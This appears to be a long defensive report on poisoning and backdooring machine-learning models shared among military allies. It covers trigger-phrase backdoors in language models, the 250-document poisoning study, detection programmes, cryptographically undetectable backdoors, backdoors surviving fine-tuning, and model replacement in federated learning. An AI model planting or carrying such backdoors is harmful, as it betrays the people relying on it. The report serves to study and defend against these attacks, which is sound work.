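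An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting the same mark on many training images and giving them all the same false label. Suppose the mark is a yellow triangle on the roof of each vehicle and the label is "lorry". The triangle is the most reliable clue to the label in those images, so the model learns to label vehicles with the triangle as lorries and otherwise behaves normally. A backdoor in a language model can use words instead. *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Staheli, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives the example of an attacker who publishes posts that link the odd phrase "symphonic paradox" to a chosen response. A model trained on those posts would then give that response when a user typed the phrase.

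All these attacks can be written as one mathematical problem. Let *D* be the honest training data, *P* the poison that the attacker adds, and *θ* the model's parameters. The engineers, who do not know about the poison, choose the parameters that give the smallest error *L* on all the data together:

*θ*ₚ = the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *D* ∪ *P*).

The attacker knows that they will do this, and chooses the poison accordingly:

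choose *P*, with at most *k* images, to maximise *A*(*θ*ₚ).

Here *A* measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. For a backdoor, *A* could be the share of marked launchers that the model misses, minus a penalty for any loss of ordinary accuracy that might arouse suspicion. The two problems are nested because the attacker must work out what model the engineers would get from a batch of poisoned data before scoring that batch.

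Suppose the allies train a model to tell lorries from tanks by engine brightness alone, using 100 images of lorries at 0.2 and 100 of tanks at 1.2. The model averages the brightness for each kind of vehicle and sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, at 0.7. The enemy has a tank with a well-shielded engine, at 0.9, and wants the model to classify it as a lorry. That requires a threshold above 0.9, so the average "lorry" must be brighter than 0.6. The enemy can achieve this by adding 67 ordinary tank images, at 1.2, labelled "lorry", or only 29 images with an unnatural brightness of 2.0. In both cases the model still classifies all 200 original images correctly.

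The unnaturally bright images are more effective but easier to catch, since no real lorry looks like that. Attackers on real models face the same trade-off with much less information. Training a large network even once can take weeks, and an outsider rarely knows what is in *D*, so the attacker has to practise on a substitute model and hope that the results carry over. Backdoors with false labels avoid most of this difficulty, because the attacker only has to add the mark and the false label, without optimising anything.

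### Five hundred marked images

In a hypothetical example, the allies' pool holds 100,000 images, 500 of which show a launcher with a yellow triangle on its roof, mislabelled "lorry". Engineers test the trained model on 10,000 new images, and it gets 9,490 right, compared with 9,500 for a model trained on clean data. Nobody would investigate a difference of 0.1 percentage points, because training the same model twice could produce it. However, the poisoned model finds only 4 in 100 launchers with a triangle, while the clean model finds 92.

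The test misses this because none of the fresh frames shows a triangle. Setting aside a tenth of the pool for testing, as engineers often do, would be worse. That tenth would contain about 50 marked launchers with false labels. The test would count the poisoned model as correct for calling nearly all of them lorries and the clean model as wrong for recognising them, so the poisoned model would score higher.

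Even after poisoning the training data, the enemy must paint triangles on real launchers and keep them free of mud, and drone cameras must capture the triangles from roughly the same angles as in the training images. Each use also risks revealing the backdoor to an analyst watching the video. An enemy with a working backdoor would therefore be wise to save it for an important operation, and until then the allies would have no failures to learn from.

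Suppose B's analysts audit the pool before training by checking 300 images at random. Half a percent of the images are poisoned, so the chance that none of the 300 is poisoned is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. An audit that takes perhaps a day therefore has an encouraging 78% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

But the auditor also has to recognise a poisoned image. If the auditor spots a false label on a small, blurred vehicle seen from above half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to 53%. If the auditor spots it one time in ten, the chance is 14%. The audit is nearly useless against clean-label poison, because the labels are correct. Even an auditor who finds a false label may take it for an ordinary error, since large datasets always contain mislabelled images. To uncover the attack, the auditor would have to notice the triangle, suspect that it matters and search for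 other images that contain it.

A bigger pool makes the audit weaker still. Ukraine's training platform holds 5 million frames, of which 500 poisoned images would be 0.01%. An audit of 300 images would have only a 3% chance of including a poisoned one, and analysts would have to check 15,000 to bring that chance back to 78%. The larger pool helps the attacker only if 500 images are still enough to plant a backdoor. If a backdoor instead requires poisoning half a percent of the data, whatever the pool's size, the attacker would need 25,000 images, which are harder to smuggle in and easier to find.

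### The 250-document study

Researchers had generally assumed that attackers need to poison a fixed share of a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on large language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text and repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

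Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers tested whether a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each successive piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models learn more from each example.

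The researchers found the same pattern in other settings. They took an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished chatbots, training them further on a smaller set of examples, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

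The main backdoor was a harmless nuisance that made the model output gibberish in response to a certain phrase, which users would notice at once. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not show that any of their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. ExecutiveGov writes that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are larger.

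Applying the figure of 250 to pictures or sound would also be a mistake. Arif warns on The Forge that attackers could poison sonar classification models to make them confuse friendly and hostile ships, but she reports no experiment. ExecutiveGov gives an example of manipulated vehicle images, also without a measurement. A, B and C can conclude only that a large pool may not protect them, and that C's few thousand frames may be enough to matter. A quantum model trained on the same frames would face the same problem.

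### Can an attacker reach the data?

An attacker who needs only 250 documents must still get them into the training data, and the backdoor must survive whatever the developers do afterwards, as The Decoder points out. Access is a serious obstacle with military data. Outsiders cannot simply add frames to the Ukrainian ministry's platform, and the recordings behind the AUKUS sonobuoy algorithms do not come from the open web. An attacker would need a spy, a careless contractor or a break-in. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning examples, but add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. RAND, an American research organisation, has separately examined how feasible such attacks are.

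Many military users, however, depend on models that began as commercial products. The Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million people used within five months, according to TechRadar. A former senior official told CNN that the tools analysts use internally are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". NATO's Maven can also run models from commercial companies. An armed force can train such a model further on guarded data, but it does not control the web pages the model first learned from.

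Outsiders can change some of those pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. The estimate is an upper limit on what might be possible, but an attacker who fell far short of it could still poison enough of the data.

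Staheli, a cyber security specialist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, told the commission on 30 April 2026 that many leading American developers draw much of their training data from the same few web-scraping providers and public collections. She calls this a "data monoculture". Poisoned data in these shared web sources could reach many apparently independent models at once. She argues that leading Chinese laboratories have more control over how their data are produced and collected.

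This weakens the safeguard of comparing results from separate models. A, B and C could each buy a chatbot from a different company and still get the same error if all three companies trained on the same poisoned pages. Each company filters the shared data differently, so some might remove what others let through. Staheli describes a weakness in how the industry works but reports no case of anyone exploiting it.

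Poisoned web pages could plausibly corrupt chatbots that summarise intelligence or draft plans, but they are much less likely to make a detector trained on labelled drone frames miss a launcher. The people who could do the most damage to the detector are the labellers, the contractors and the enemy forces being filmed. The objection that attackers lack access to training data is therefore fairly strong for specialised military models, but weak for the general-purpose models that officers already use every day.

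### Filtering the data

Defenders can try to remove poisoned data before training. Staheli recommends that organisations verify where data came from, use automated tools to look for anomalies and employ people to review quality. One automated method is to train a model only on a small set of images that the allies trust completely, run it on the rest of the pool, and send a human every image whose label differs from the model's prediction. This should catch a launcher labelled "lorry", with or without a triangle, because the trusted model has never learned to associate the triangle with lorries.

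Suppose such a filter catches 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. In the pool of 100,000, it flags 450 of the 500 poisoned images and 1,990 clean ones. Analysts would review 2,440 images, 18% of them poisoned. This is far more efficient than drawing 300 at random, and with 450 triangles in one set, an analyst may well notice the pattern.

Fifty poisoned images would remain, which may be too few, because a backdoor seems to need a minimum number of examples. In the study of language models, 250 documents worked and 100 did not. If a vehicle model had a similar minimum, a filter that caught 90% would force the attacker to plant 2,500 images to get 250 through, and the larger number would be easier to notice.

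Filtering affects the allies unevenly. A filter built on A's images may flag C's unfamiliar terrain as an anomaly. If the allies discard everything it flags, they may lose the frames they wanted from C. Clean-label poison is also hard to filter because its images match their labels. If the partners use federated learning, A and B cannot filter C's frames at all, because the partners never see each other's frames.

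### Searching a finished model

An armed force that buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, therefore started a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors, or "trojans", in models that somebody else had trained. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, began work in 2020, and two years later extended it to include removing backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods of detection.

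Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick, and works best on small models when the inspector has other models to compare them with. It is much less effective on large models, because the traces of a backdoor are faint among so many parameters.

Trigger inversion starts from the suspected misbehaviour and works backwards to find what would cause it. An inspector of the vehicle model would search for the smallest patch that makes it call almost any launcher a lorry. In a sound model, such a patch might have to cover most of the vehicle, so if a small triangle is enough, something is wrong with the model. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. An inspector might have to search for a patch for every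 way the model could mistake one class of object for another, and there are 90 of these in a model with 10 classes and almost a million in a model with 1,000.

Triggers are even harder to find in language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, and an inspector cannot search for the right one through small adjustments, as they can with the brightness of a pixel. Attackers can also use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. They also found that methods developed for images often failed on language until the teams had substantially reworked them. An ally should therefore not assume that a good detector for aerial images will work on sonar.

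The TrojAI teams also discovered backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows only in green fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this "natural trojan" just like a deliberate one. Staheli notes that mislabelled examples and other poor data can also create backdoors by accident. If most of C's launchers stood in snow, a model might learn to treat snow as a sign of a launcher, and an inspector would find a trigger that nobody had planted deliberately. A backdoor in a model that C helped to train is therefore not proof that anyone in C put it there, and allies should remember this before they accuse one another.

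Reese and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely, even after finding it, without damaging the model's ordinary performance. The techniques they tried reduce the danger, but the owner cannot be certain that the model is clean. In wartime, commanders could have to choose between a model they know to be compromised and no model at all, unless they have kept an earlier version that they trust.

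### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors will not catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their first construction uses digital signatures, strings of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker builds a model that checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and if not, it gives the same answer as a model without the backdoor. Testers without the key could query the model for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor.

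An engineer who reads the parameters might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for certain simple kinds of model, which draw some of their parameters at random and train only the rest. The attacker uses the normal training procedure on unaltered data but draws the random numbers in a subtly skewed way. Even an inspector who has all the parameters and training data cannot tell this model from a clean one without solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

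In both constructions the attacker trains the model rather than just adding frames to the data, so the theorem concerns a dishonest supplier more than a poisoned pool. That paper also does not extend the second result to the large networks that armed forces buy. A trigger that depends on exact digits would probably not survive being painted on a roof and filmed from a moving drone, though it could survive in a document or a data file. TrojAI's detectors can still catch many cruder backdoors and are worth using. But if C's contractor trains the model, A and B cannot tell from a clean inspection report whether the contractor was honest.

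## How one partner's compromise can spread through a shared model

If C's contractor has hidden a backdoor in the model it delivers, A and B may hope to remove it by training the model further on their own frames. They would probably do this anyway, because a model trained on C's terrain needs adapting to theirs. This fine-tuning is one of two ways allies can build on each other's work without pooling their data. The other is federated learning, in which they exchange only model updates.

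Armed forces have good reasons to exchange models instead of training data. In *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*, Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019) considered how the United States, Britain and a third country might train a model together. The team came from IBM, the US Army Research Laboratory, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and two universities. They point out that the data may be too large to exchange, or may reveal sensitive details of the equipment that collected it. But each partner then accepts a model without seeing the data used to train it.

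### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Researchers test whether a backdoor survives retraining by planting one, fine-tuning the model on clean data as an unsuspecting recipient would, and counting how often the trigger still works. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained a language model to reveal its confidential instructions when the length of its input met a certain condition, then retrained it for an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The retrained model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

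How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on how the attacker planted it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) covers models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a drone that steers itself. After fine-tuning on clean data, an older kind of backdoor worked 32% to 39% of the time. A new kind worked 95% and 92% of the time in two simulators and 80% of the time on real robots. To plant the new kind, the researchers measured which parts of the model change least during fine-tuning and put the backdoor only in those parts.

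*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found an even higher survival rate for backdoors in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. After retraining on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in one test environment and every time in another. The clean examples in the second environment came from the same source as the poisoned ones, with the malicious examples removed, so the retraining should have been a strong defence. However, the researchers had poisoned between a quarter and a half of the original training data. A contractor who trains the whole model could poison that much, but an outsider slipping frames into a shared pool could not.

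A short calculation helps to explain these differences. Let *L*ᵦ be the model's error on the attacker's task, so that a small *L*ᵦ means a strong backdoor. A gradient lists how fast an error grows as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. After one small training step of size *η* on clean data, the error on the attacker's task is roughly

new *L*ᵦ ≈ old *L*ᵦ − *η* (*g*_clean · *g*_backdoor),

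where the two *g*'s are the gradients for the honest task and the attacker's task. If their product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens it, and if it is near zero, the backdoor stays much as it was. A's frames contain no yellow triangles, so they may give the training program little reason to change the parameters that respond to triangles.

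*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses this approximation to study which backdoors last. In the training sequence it examined, the attack's success fell most when the model trained on worked examples. Some attacks still succeeded after a later stage of training by reward. Retraining does sometimes help, as it did with the language-switching backdoor described earlier, which slowly faded under clean training.

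Fine-tuning can also activate backdoors that were dormant when the recipient received the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a way to build such backdoors into image-processing models. If A inspected one of these models on arrival, it would find nothing, and its engineers would then activate the backdoor by adapting the model to local terrain. A therefore has to repeat the inspection after fine-tuning.

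A more thorough remedy is distillation, in which A runs the supplied model on its own clean frames, trains a new model to give the same answers, and discards the original. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that conventional backdoors do not survive distillation, but it describes a new one that does. The new backdoor was designed to let owners prove that somebody had copied their model, though an attacker could presumably use the same method. Distillation is still a better precaution than fine-tuning alone against an attacker who has not planned for it.

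### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, where data is often too private or too large to collect. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) discusses allied forces using federated learning to train language models. The expected benefits are lower bandwidth use and a wider range of operational experience to draw on.

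In the invented alliance, a round begins when B's server sends the current shared model, *G*, to all three partners. Each partner trains its copy on its own frames for a while, works out how far every parameter has moved, and sends those changes back as its update, *Δ*. The server averages the three updates and adds the result to the shared model:

new *G* = *G* + (*Δ*_A + *Δ*_B + *Δ*_C)/3.

Suppose one parameter is 0. Training on A's frames moves it to 0.1, B's to −0.1 and C's to 0.03, and the server averages these values to get 0.01. The server does the same for every other parameter and begins the next round. Training may take thousands of rounds. Many programmes weight each update by the partner's share of the data instead of counting all partners equally. A would then have the most influence because it has most of the images.

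### Model replacement

Averaging the partners' numbers reduces the effect of small errors, but one partner can still shift the result by sending a very large number. Suppose the shared value is 0. Partners A and B send 0.1 and −0.1, and an intruder who controls partner C's training computer sends 3. The new shared value is the average, (0.1 − 0.1 + 3)/3 = 1. The intruder wanted a value of 1 and sent three times that because averaging divides each partner's number by three.

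Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. An attacker who does it to every parameter at once can replace the whole shared model with a backdoored one that performs well. The attacker doesn't need to know what the others will send, because honest updates roughly cancel out as training nears its end. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, had already proved that weighting the partners differently doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. If the server adds up the updates with fixed weights, one participant who knows the other updates can produce any result.

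Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. In each round, the server picked ten of the 100 participants at random. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds, such as green ones or ones in front of a striped wall. One malicious participant in a single round was enough to make the backdoor work almost 100% of the time, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Poisoning that participant's training images without enlarging its update had no effect. A second experiment, on predicting the next word in a sentence, used the posts of about 80,000 people, treating each person as a participant. Eight compromised participants achieved the same result as 400 using data poisoning alone.

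The backdoors faded as honest participants kept training. The one for green cars faded faster than the one for striped walls, perhaps because the honest participants' pictures were more like those of green cars. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may disappear over time, and describes model replacement as less realistic because it assumes a more powerful attacker.

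These objections are weaker for a small alliance than for thousands of phones. The server rarely picks any one phone, but C takes part in every round and can renew the backdoor whenever it fades. The intruder also has to multiply the update by only 3, instead of the 100 required in the experiment, so the update stands out less. The alliance does have the advantage of knowing who its members are, and it can ask to inspect C's computers.

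Any of this can happen even if C's government is loyal. A Byzantine participant is a partner in joint training whose updates may be arbitrary or malicious, whether or not the partner knows it. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled computers and biased data among the causes of such updates.

### Combining updates without trusting every partner

The server could shrink any update that is too large. If it cut C's 3 down to 0.2, the average would be 0.07 instead of 1. But C could send 0.2 every round, and after 15 rounds the shared value would reach 1 unless A's and B's training pushed it back. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can get a backdoored model past fairly sophisticated checks by training it with a penalty for looking unusual.

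Another option, called robust aggregation, is to replace the average with a rule that resists outliers. The median is the simplest such rule. The server sorts −0.1, 0.1 and 3 and takes the middle value, 0.1. The median would still be 0.1 if C sent a million.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that compares whole updates instead of one parameter at a time. If there are *n* partners and up to *f* of them may be Byzantine, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It then adopts only the update with the lowest score. Suppose five partners send −0.1, 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 3, and one may be Byzantine, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The score of 0 is 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125, the lowest, while the score of 3 is about 16.5, so Krum adopts 0.

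Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 to be smaller than *n*, so it tolerates up to 14 Byzantine participants among 32, one among 5 and none among 3. In an alliance of three partners, such as AUKUS, with one of them Byzantine, *n* − *f* − 2 is zero. The original version of Krum then has no neighbouring updates to compare each update with, so it cannot be used.

Later work has relaxed this condition. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different Krum that keeps one more neighbour for each update. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved that this version is robust whenever *n* is greater than 2*f*, and so is MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates. One of three participants can then be Byzantine. But the guarantee only limits the error in proportion to how much the honest partners differ. For MultiKrum with one Byzantine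 participant, the upper limit on the squared error is 1.7 times the honest partners' average squared spread if there are 32 partners, and 9.7 times if there are three. The actual error may be much smaller.

### When honest partners disagree

The median has the same weakness. When A sent 0.1 and B sent −0.1, nothing C sent could move the median outside that range. But suppose A flies over desert and B over snow, and training on these different frames leads A to send 2 and B to send −2 for the same parameter. Any value C sends between −2 and 2 is then the median, and the server adopts it exactly. C can do this separately for every parameter on which A and B disagree. A median therefore protects against one compromised partner among three only if the two honest partners broadly agree.

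Adding partners does not always protect the shared model. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine participants send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the shared parameter moves in the wrong direction.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much disagreement any method can stand. They describe it by two numbers, *G* and *B*. The honest partners' gradients may differ from their joint gradient by an average squared distance of at most *G*² + *B*² times the joint gradient squared. No method can then guarantee a good model unless

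*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²).

If *B* is 0, this is the usual requirement that a majority of partners be honest. With one Byzantine partner, the guarantee fails once *B*² reaches 1 if there are three partners in total, or 30 if there are 32. Even below the limit, the smallest error that any method can guarantee grows with *G*² and with *f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*). If *B*² is 0.5 and one partner is Byzantine, that fraction is 59 times larger for three partners than for 32.

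The proof compares two situations. In one, C is compromised, and A and B are honest but film different things. In the other, A is compromised, and B and C are honest. If both produce the same three updates, the server cannot tell them apart, so it must treat them the same way and will be wrong in at least one. No rule can avoid this error without information from outside the updates. However, the theorem describes the worst case, and allies who film similar vehicles with similar cameras may be far from it.

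National forces' models can disagree for many reasons even when no partner is compromised. Verma and colleagues list cameras with different resolutions, labels with different meanings, classes of object that some partners have never seen, and unequal amounts of data. Their remedies include exchanging a small number of samples and using each partner's model only for the conditions in which it was trained. Both could reduce this disagreement, but exchanging samples requires permission to share them. Mako warns in a commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that much of the sensor data behind AUKUS's undersea systems may be classified or incomplete.

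### What happened with four and six hospitals

Most tests of robust aggregation use dozens of equal participants, so they provide little evidence about three or four unequal allies. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules on medical data from real groups of four and six hospitals or regions. The study made each participant the attacker in turn and used more than 54,000 training runs. With four hospitals and one attacker, Krum and two related rules were invalid, and a rule that discards the highest and lowest values became identical to the median. With two attackers among four, no robust rule was valid.

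The most relevant result for A, B and C comes from a skin-disease dataset in which one of six centres held 53% of the images. Weighting each centre's update by the amount of data it held raised accuracy when every centre was honest. However, a weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side, so a centre with more than half the weight always determines it. The largest centre's update therefore became the shared model's update in every round, and the other five gained practically nothing by taking part. If A holds more than half the alliance's images, a weighted median would give it the same control, and an intruder on A's training server would gain that control too.

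Malkani also measured how much of the damage came from the attack itself. When a large partner turns malicious, the others also lose its honest data, so he repeated each run with the attacker absent. In the skin-disease group, losing the largest centre's data lowered the plain median's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and the centre's attack lowered it by only 3.8 more. The weighted median lost 11.4 points from the missing data and another 25.1 from the attack, which left it close to random guessing. Allies who looked only at the total loss could therefore mistake a working defence for a broken one. Expelling a compromised partner may also reduce accuracy more than the attack did.

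Robust rules tend to discount the most unusual participant, even when nobody is attacking. In the heart-disease group, this was the smallest hospital, which had 30 patients and only half to two-thirds of its normal influence. In the other two groups, the same kinds of rule mostly discounted the larger participants. C could also be discounted, because its terrain is unfamiliar.

A defence can make the damage worse. In one attack on the heart-disease group, the malicious update stayed within the normal spread of the honest ones, and the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median but only 0.3 under plain averaging. The best trade-off in these tests was an unweighted rule that limits how far each update can pull the result. It barely reduced performance when all partners were honest, and it kept the damage from an attack by the largest partner below 3 points in the heart-disease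 and skin-disease groups, though the damage reached 8.7 points in the third.

Malkani's study is a preprint by one author, using simple models and medical data. Its attacks aimed to make the model less accurate, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor attack more effective. One danger is that Krum adopts a single update whole, so if that update is the attacker's, no honest ones dilute it. Malkani's results are therefore a good guide to sabotage in a small group, but a rule that did well in his tests could still let a backdoor through.

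### Secrecy and inspection

Every robust rule described so far requires the server to see each partner's update, and an update can reveal something about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone. Some of its parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the user typed. An update from C might similarly show that C has pictures of a launcher it has never admitted to seeing.

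Bonawitz and colleagues' solution, secure aggregation, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of partners secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the updates are still 0.1, −0.1 and 3, and that A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7.

| Partner | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
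| A | 0.1 | + 5 + 2 | 7.1 |
| B | −0.1 | − 5 + 7 | 1.9 |
| C | 3 | − 2 − 7 | −6 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The masks cancel and the server gets the correct average, 1, but it cannot tell that C sent the 3. The actual method uses much larger random numbers, chosen so that each masked update looks like noise, and can recover if some participants drop out. But Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all participants follow the rules, and designed the method to protect them from a prying server, not to protect the model from a participant.

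A median needs the three separate values, and the server now has only their sum. Recent defences also need separate updates. *FedSurrogate* (2026) compares the participants' updates with one another, identifies suspects, and replaces the most affected parts of a suspect's update with the corresponding parts from the most similar trusted participant. The server can't do any of this if masking makes the updates look like noise. Even without the masks, copying parts of A's update into C's would discard some of what C's model had learned about its own terrain.

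Secure aggregation would also prevent the three partners from inspecting each other's updates, while giving them rather weak secrecy. The sum of updates from thousands of phones reveals very little about any one phone. With only three partners, A can subtract its own update from the total and learn the sum of B's and C's. If A and C cooperate, they can work out B's update exactly.

Inspecting the data would reveal more than inspecting updates, but classification rules often forbid it. Where partners are allowed to share data, Verma and colleagues propose a "data curator", software that accepts or rejects each contribution according to its quality, its usefulness and how much the partner is trusted. Their calculations suggest that a partner gains from pooling whenever the number of correct examples increases. Suppose A has 100,000 frames, 2% of them wrongly labelled, and C offers 5,000, of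 which 500 are wrong. The number of correct frames would rise from 98,000 to 102,500, so by that measure A should accept. This is sensible if C's errors are random, but if the 500 frames show launchers with yellow triangles on their roofs, A would be accepting a backdoor. Verma and colleagues recognise that partners need protection from deliberately bad data, but this calculation does not provide it.

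The choice between secrecy and inspection also affects what the allies can do after a break-in. Suppose they discover that an intruder spent part of last year on C's training server. If B kept every partner's updates, investigators could look for the round in which C's began to change and return to a copy of the model from just before it. With secure aggregation, B has only the sum of the partners' updates for each round. Unless C kept its own records and the intruder didn't tamper with them, the allies would have to guess when the attack began, go back to an earlier copy and retrain from it.

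## How quantum machine learning models can be attacked

If B ran the shared model on its quantum processor, the allies would still face mislabelled frames and malicious updates. They would also have to protect the step that turns a frame into a quantum state, the software that prepares the circuit, and the machine that runs it. Researchers have devised attacks on all three and tested them mostly in simulations of small circuits.

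### Inside a quantum classifier

A quantum classifier must first turn its data into a quantum state. A qubit in the state |0⟩ always gives 0 when measured, and one in the state |1⟩ always gives 1. Suppose ordinary software has already reduced an image of a vehicle to two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8.

Amplitude encoding uses the numbers themselves as amplitudes. For a data point with *N* numbers, the state is

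|*φ*⟩ = *x*₀|0⟩ + *x*₁|1⟩ + … + *x*_{*N*−1}|*N* − 1⟩.

This takes only log₂ *N* qubits, so one is enough for the example:

|*φ*⟩ = 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩.

For the data point (0.6, 0.8), a measurement gives 0 with a probability of 0.6², or 36%, and 1 with a probability of 0.8², or 64%. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the software must rescale most data points first. Rescaling turns (3, 4) into the same state as (0.6, 0.8), so the model can't distinguish a bright image from a uniformly dimmer copy.

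Angle encoding uses one qubit for each number and rotates the qubit by that number:

*R*_Y(*x*)|0⟩ = cos(*x*/2)|0⟩ + sin(*x*/2)|1⟩.

The example now needs two qubits. The 0.6 becomes 0.955|0⟩ + 0.296|1⟩ and the 0.8 becomes 0.921|0⟩ + 0.389|1⟩, so measuring the first qubit gives a 1 9% of the time and measuring the second gives a 1 15% of the time. Nine qubits can hold 9 numbers by angle encoding or 512 by amplitude encoding, but amplitude encoding takes a more complicated circuit and is more sensitive to noise, the random errors in today's quantum hardware.

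The state then passes through the adjustable circuit. Some of its gates rotate single qubits by angles that training can change, and others link pairs of qubits, so that the result for one depends on the other. The machine then measures each qubit many times and outputs the share of 0s minus the share of 1s, a number between −1 and 1. With no adjustable gates, the amplitude-encoded example would give 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, and the angle-encoded one would give 0.83 and 0.70. An ordinary program converts such numbers into "tank" or "lorry".

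As in the earlier one-qubit example, an ordinary computer adjusts the angles to reduce the error. It cannot observe the circuit's intermediate states, so to find which way to adjust each angle, it runs the circuit with that angle a quarter turn higher, then a quarter turn lower, and takes half the difference between the results. A circuit with 100 adjustable angles must therefore be run at 200 extra settings for every training image, many times at each setting. As a result, retraining a quantum model after someone has poisoned it takes a lot of time on a quantum computer.

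### Small changes to the input

Evasion attacks work on quantum models much as they do on classical ones. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) fooled simulated quantum classifiers by altering images of handwritten digits in ways a person would not notice. Training the classifiers on the altered images made them considerably more robust, at least against the attack that produced those images.

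Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, argued that the problem gets worse as quantum models grow. Let *d* = 2ⁿ be the number of amplitudes in a state of *n* qubits, and let *μ* be the share of states that the model already gets wrong. Suppose an attacker can move a state by a distance *ε*, and the owner wants at most a share *R* of all states to lie that close to an error. Then *ε* has to satisfy

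*ε*² < (4/*d*) ln(2/(*μ*(1 − *R*))).

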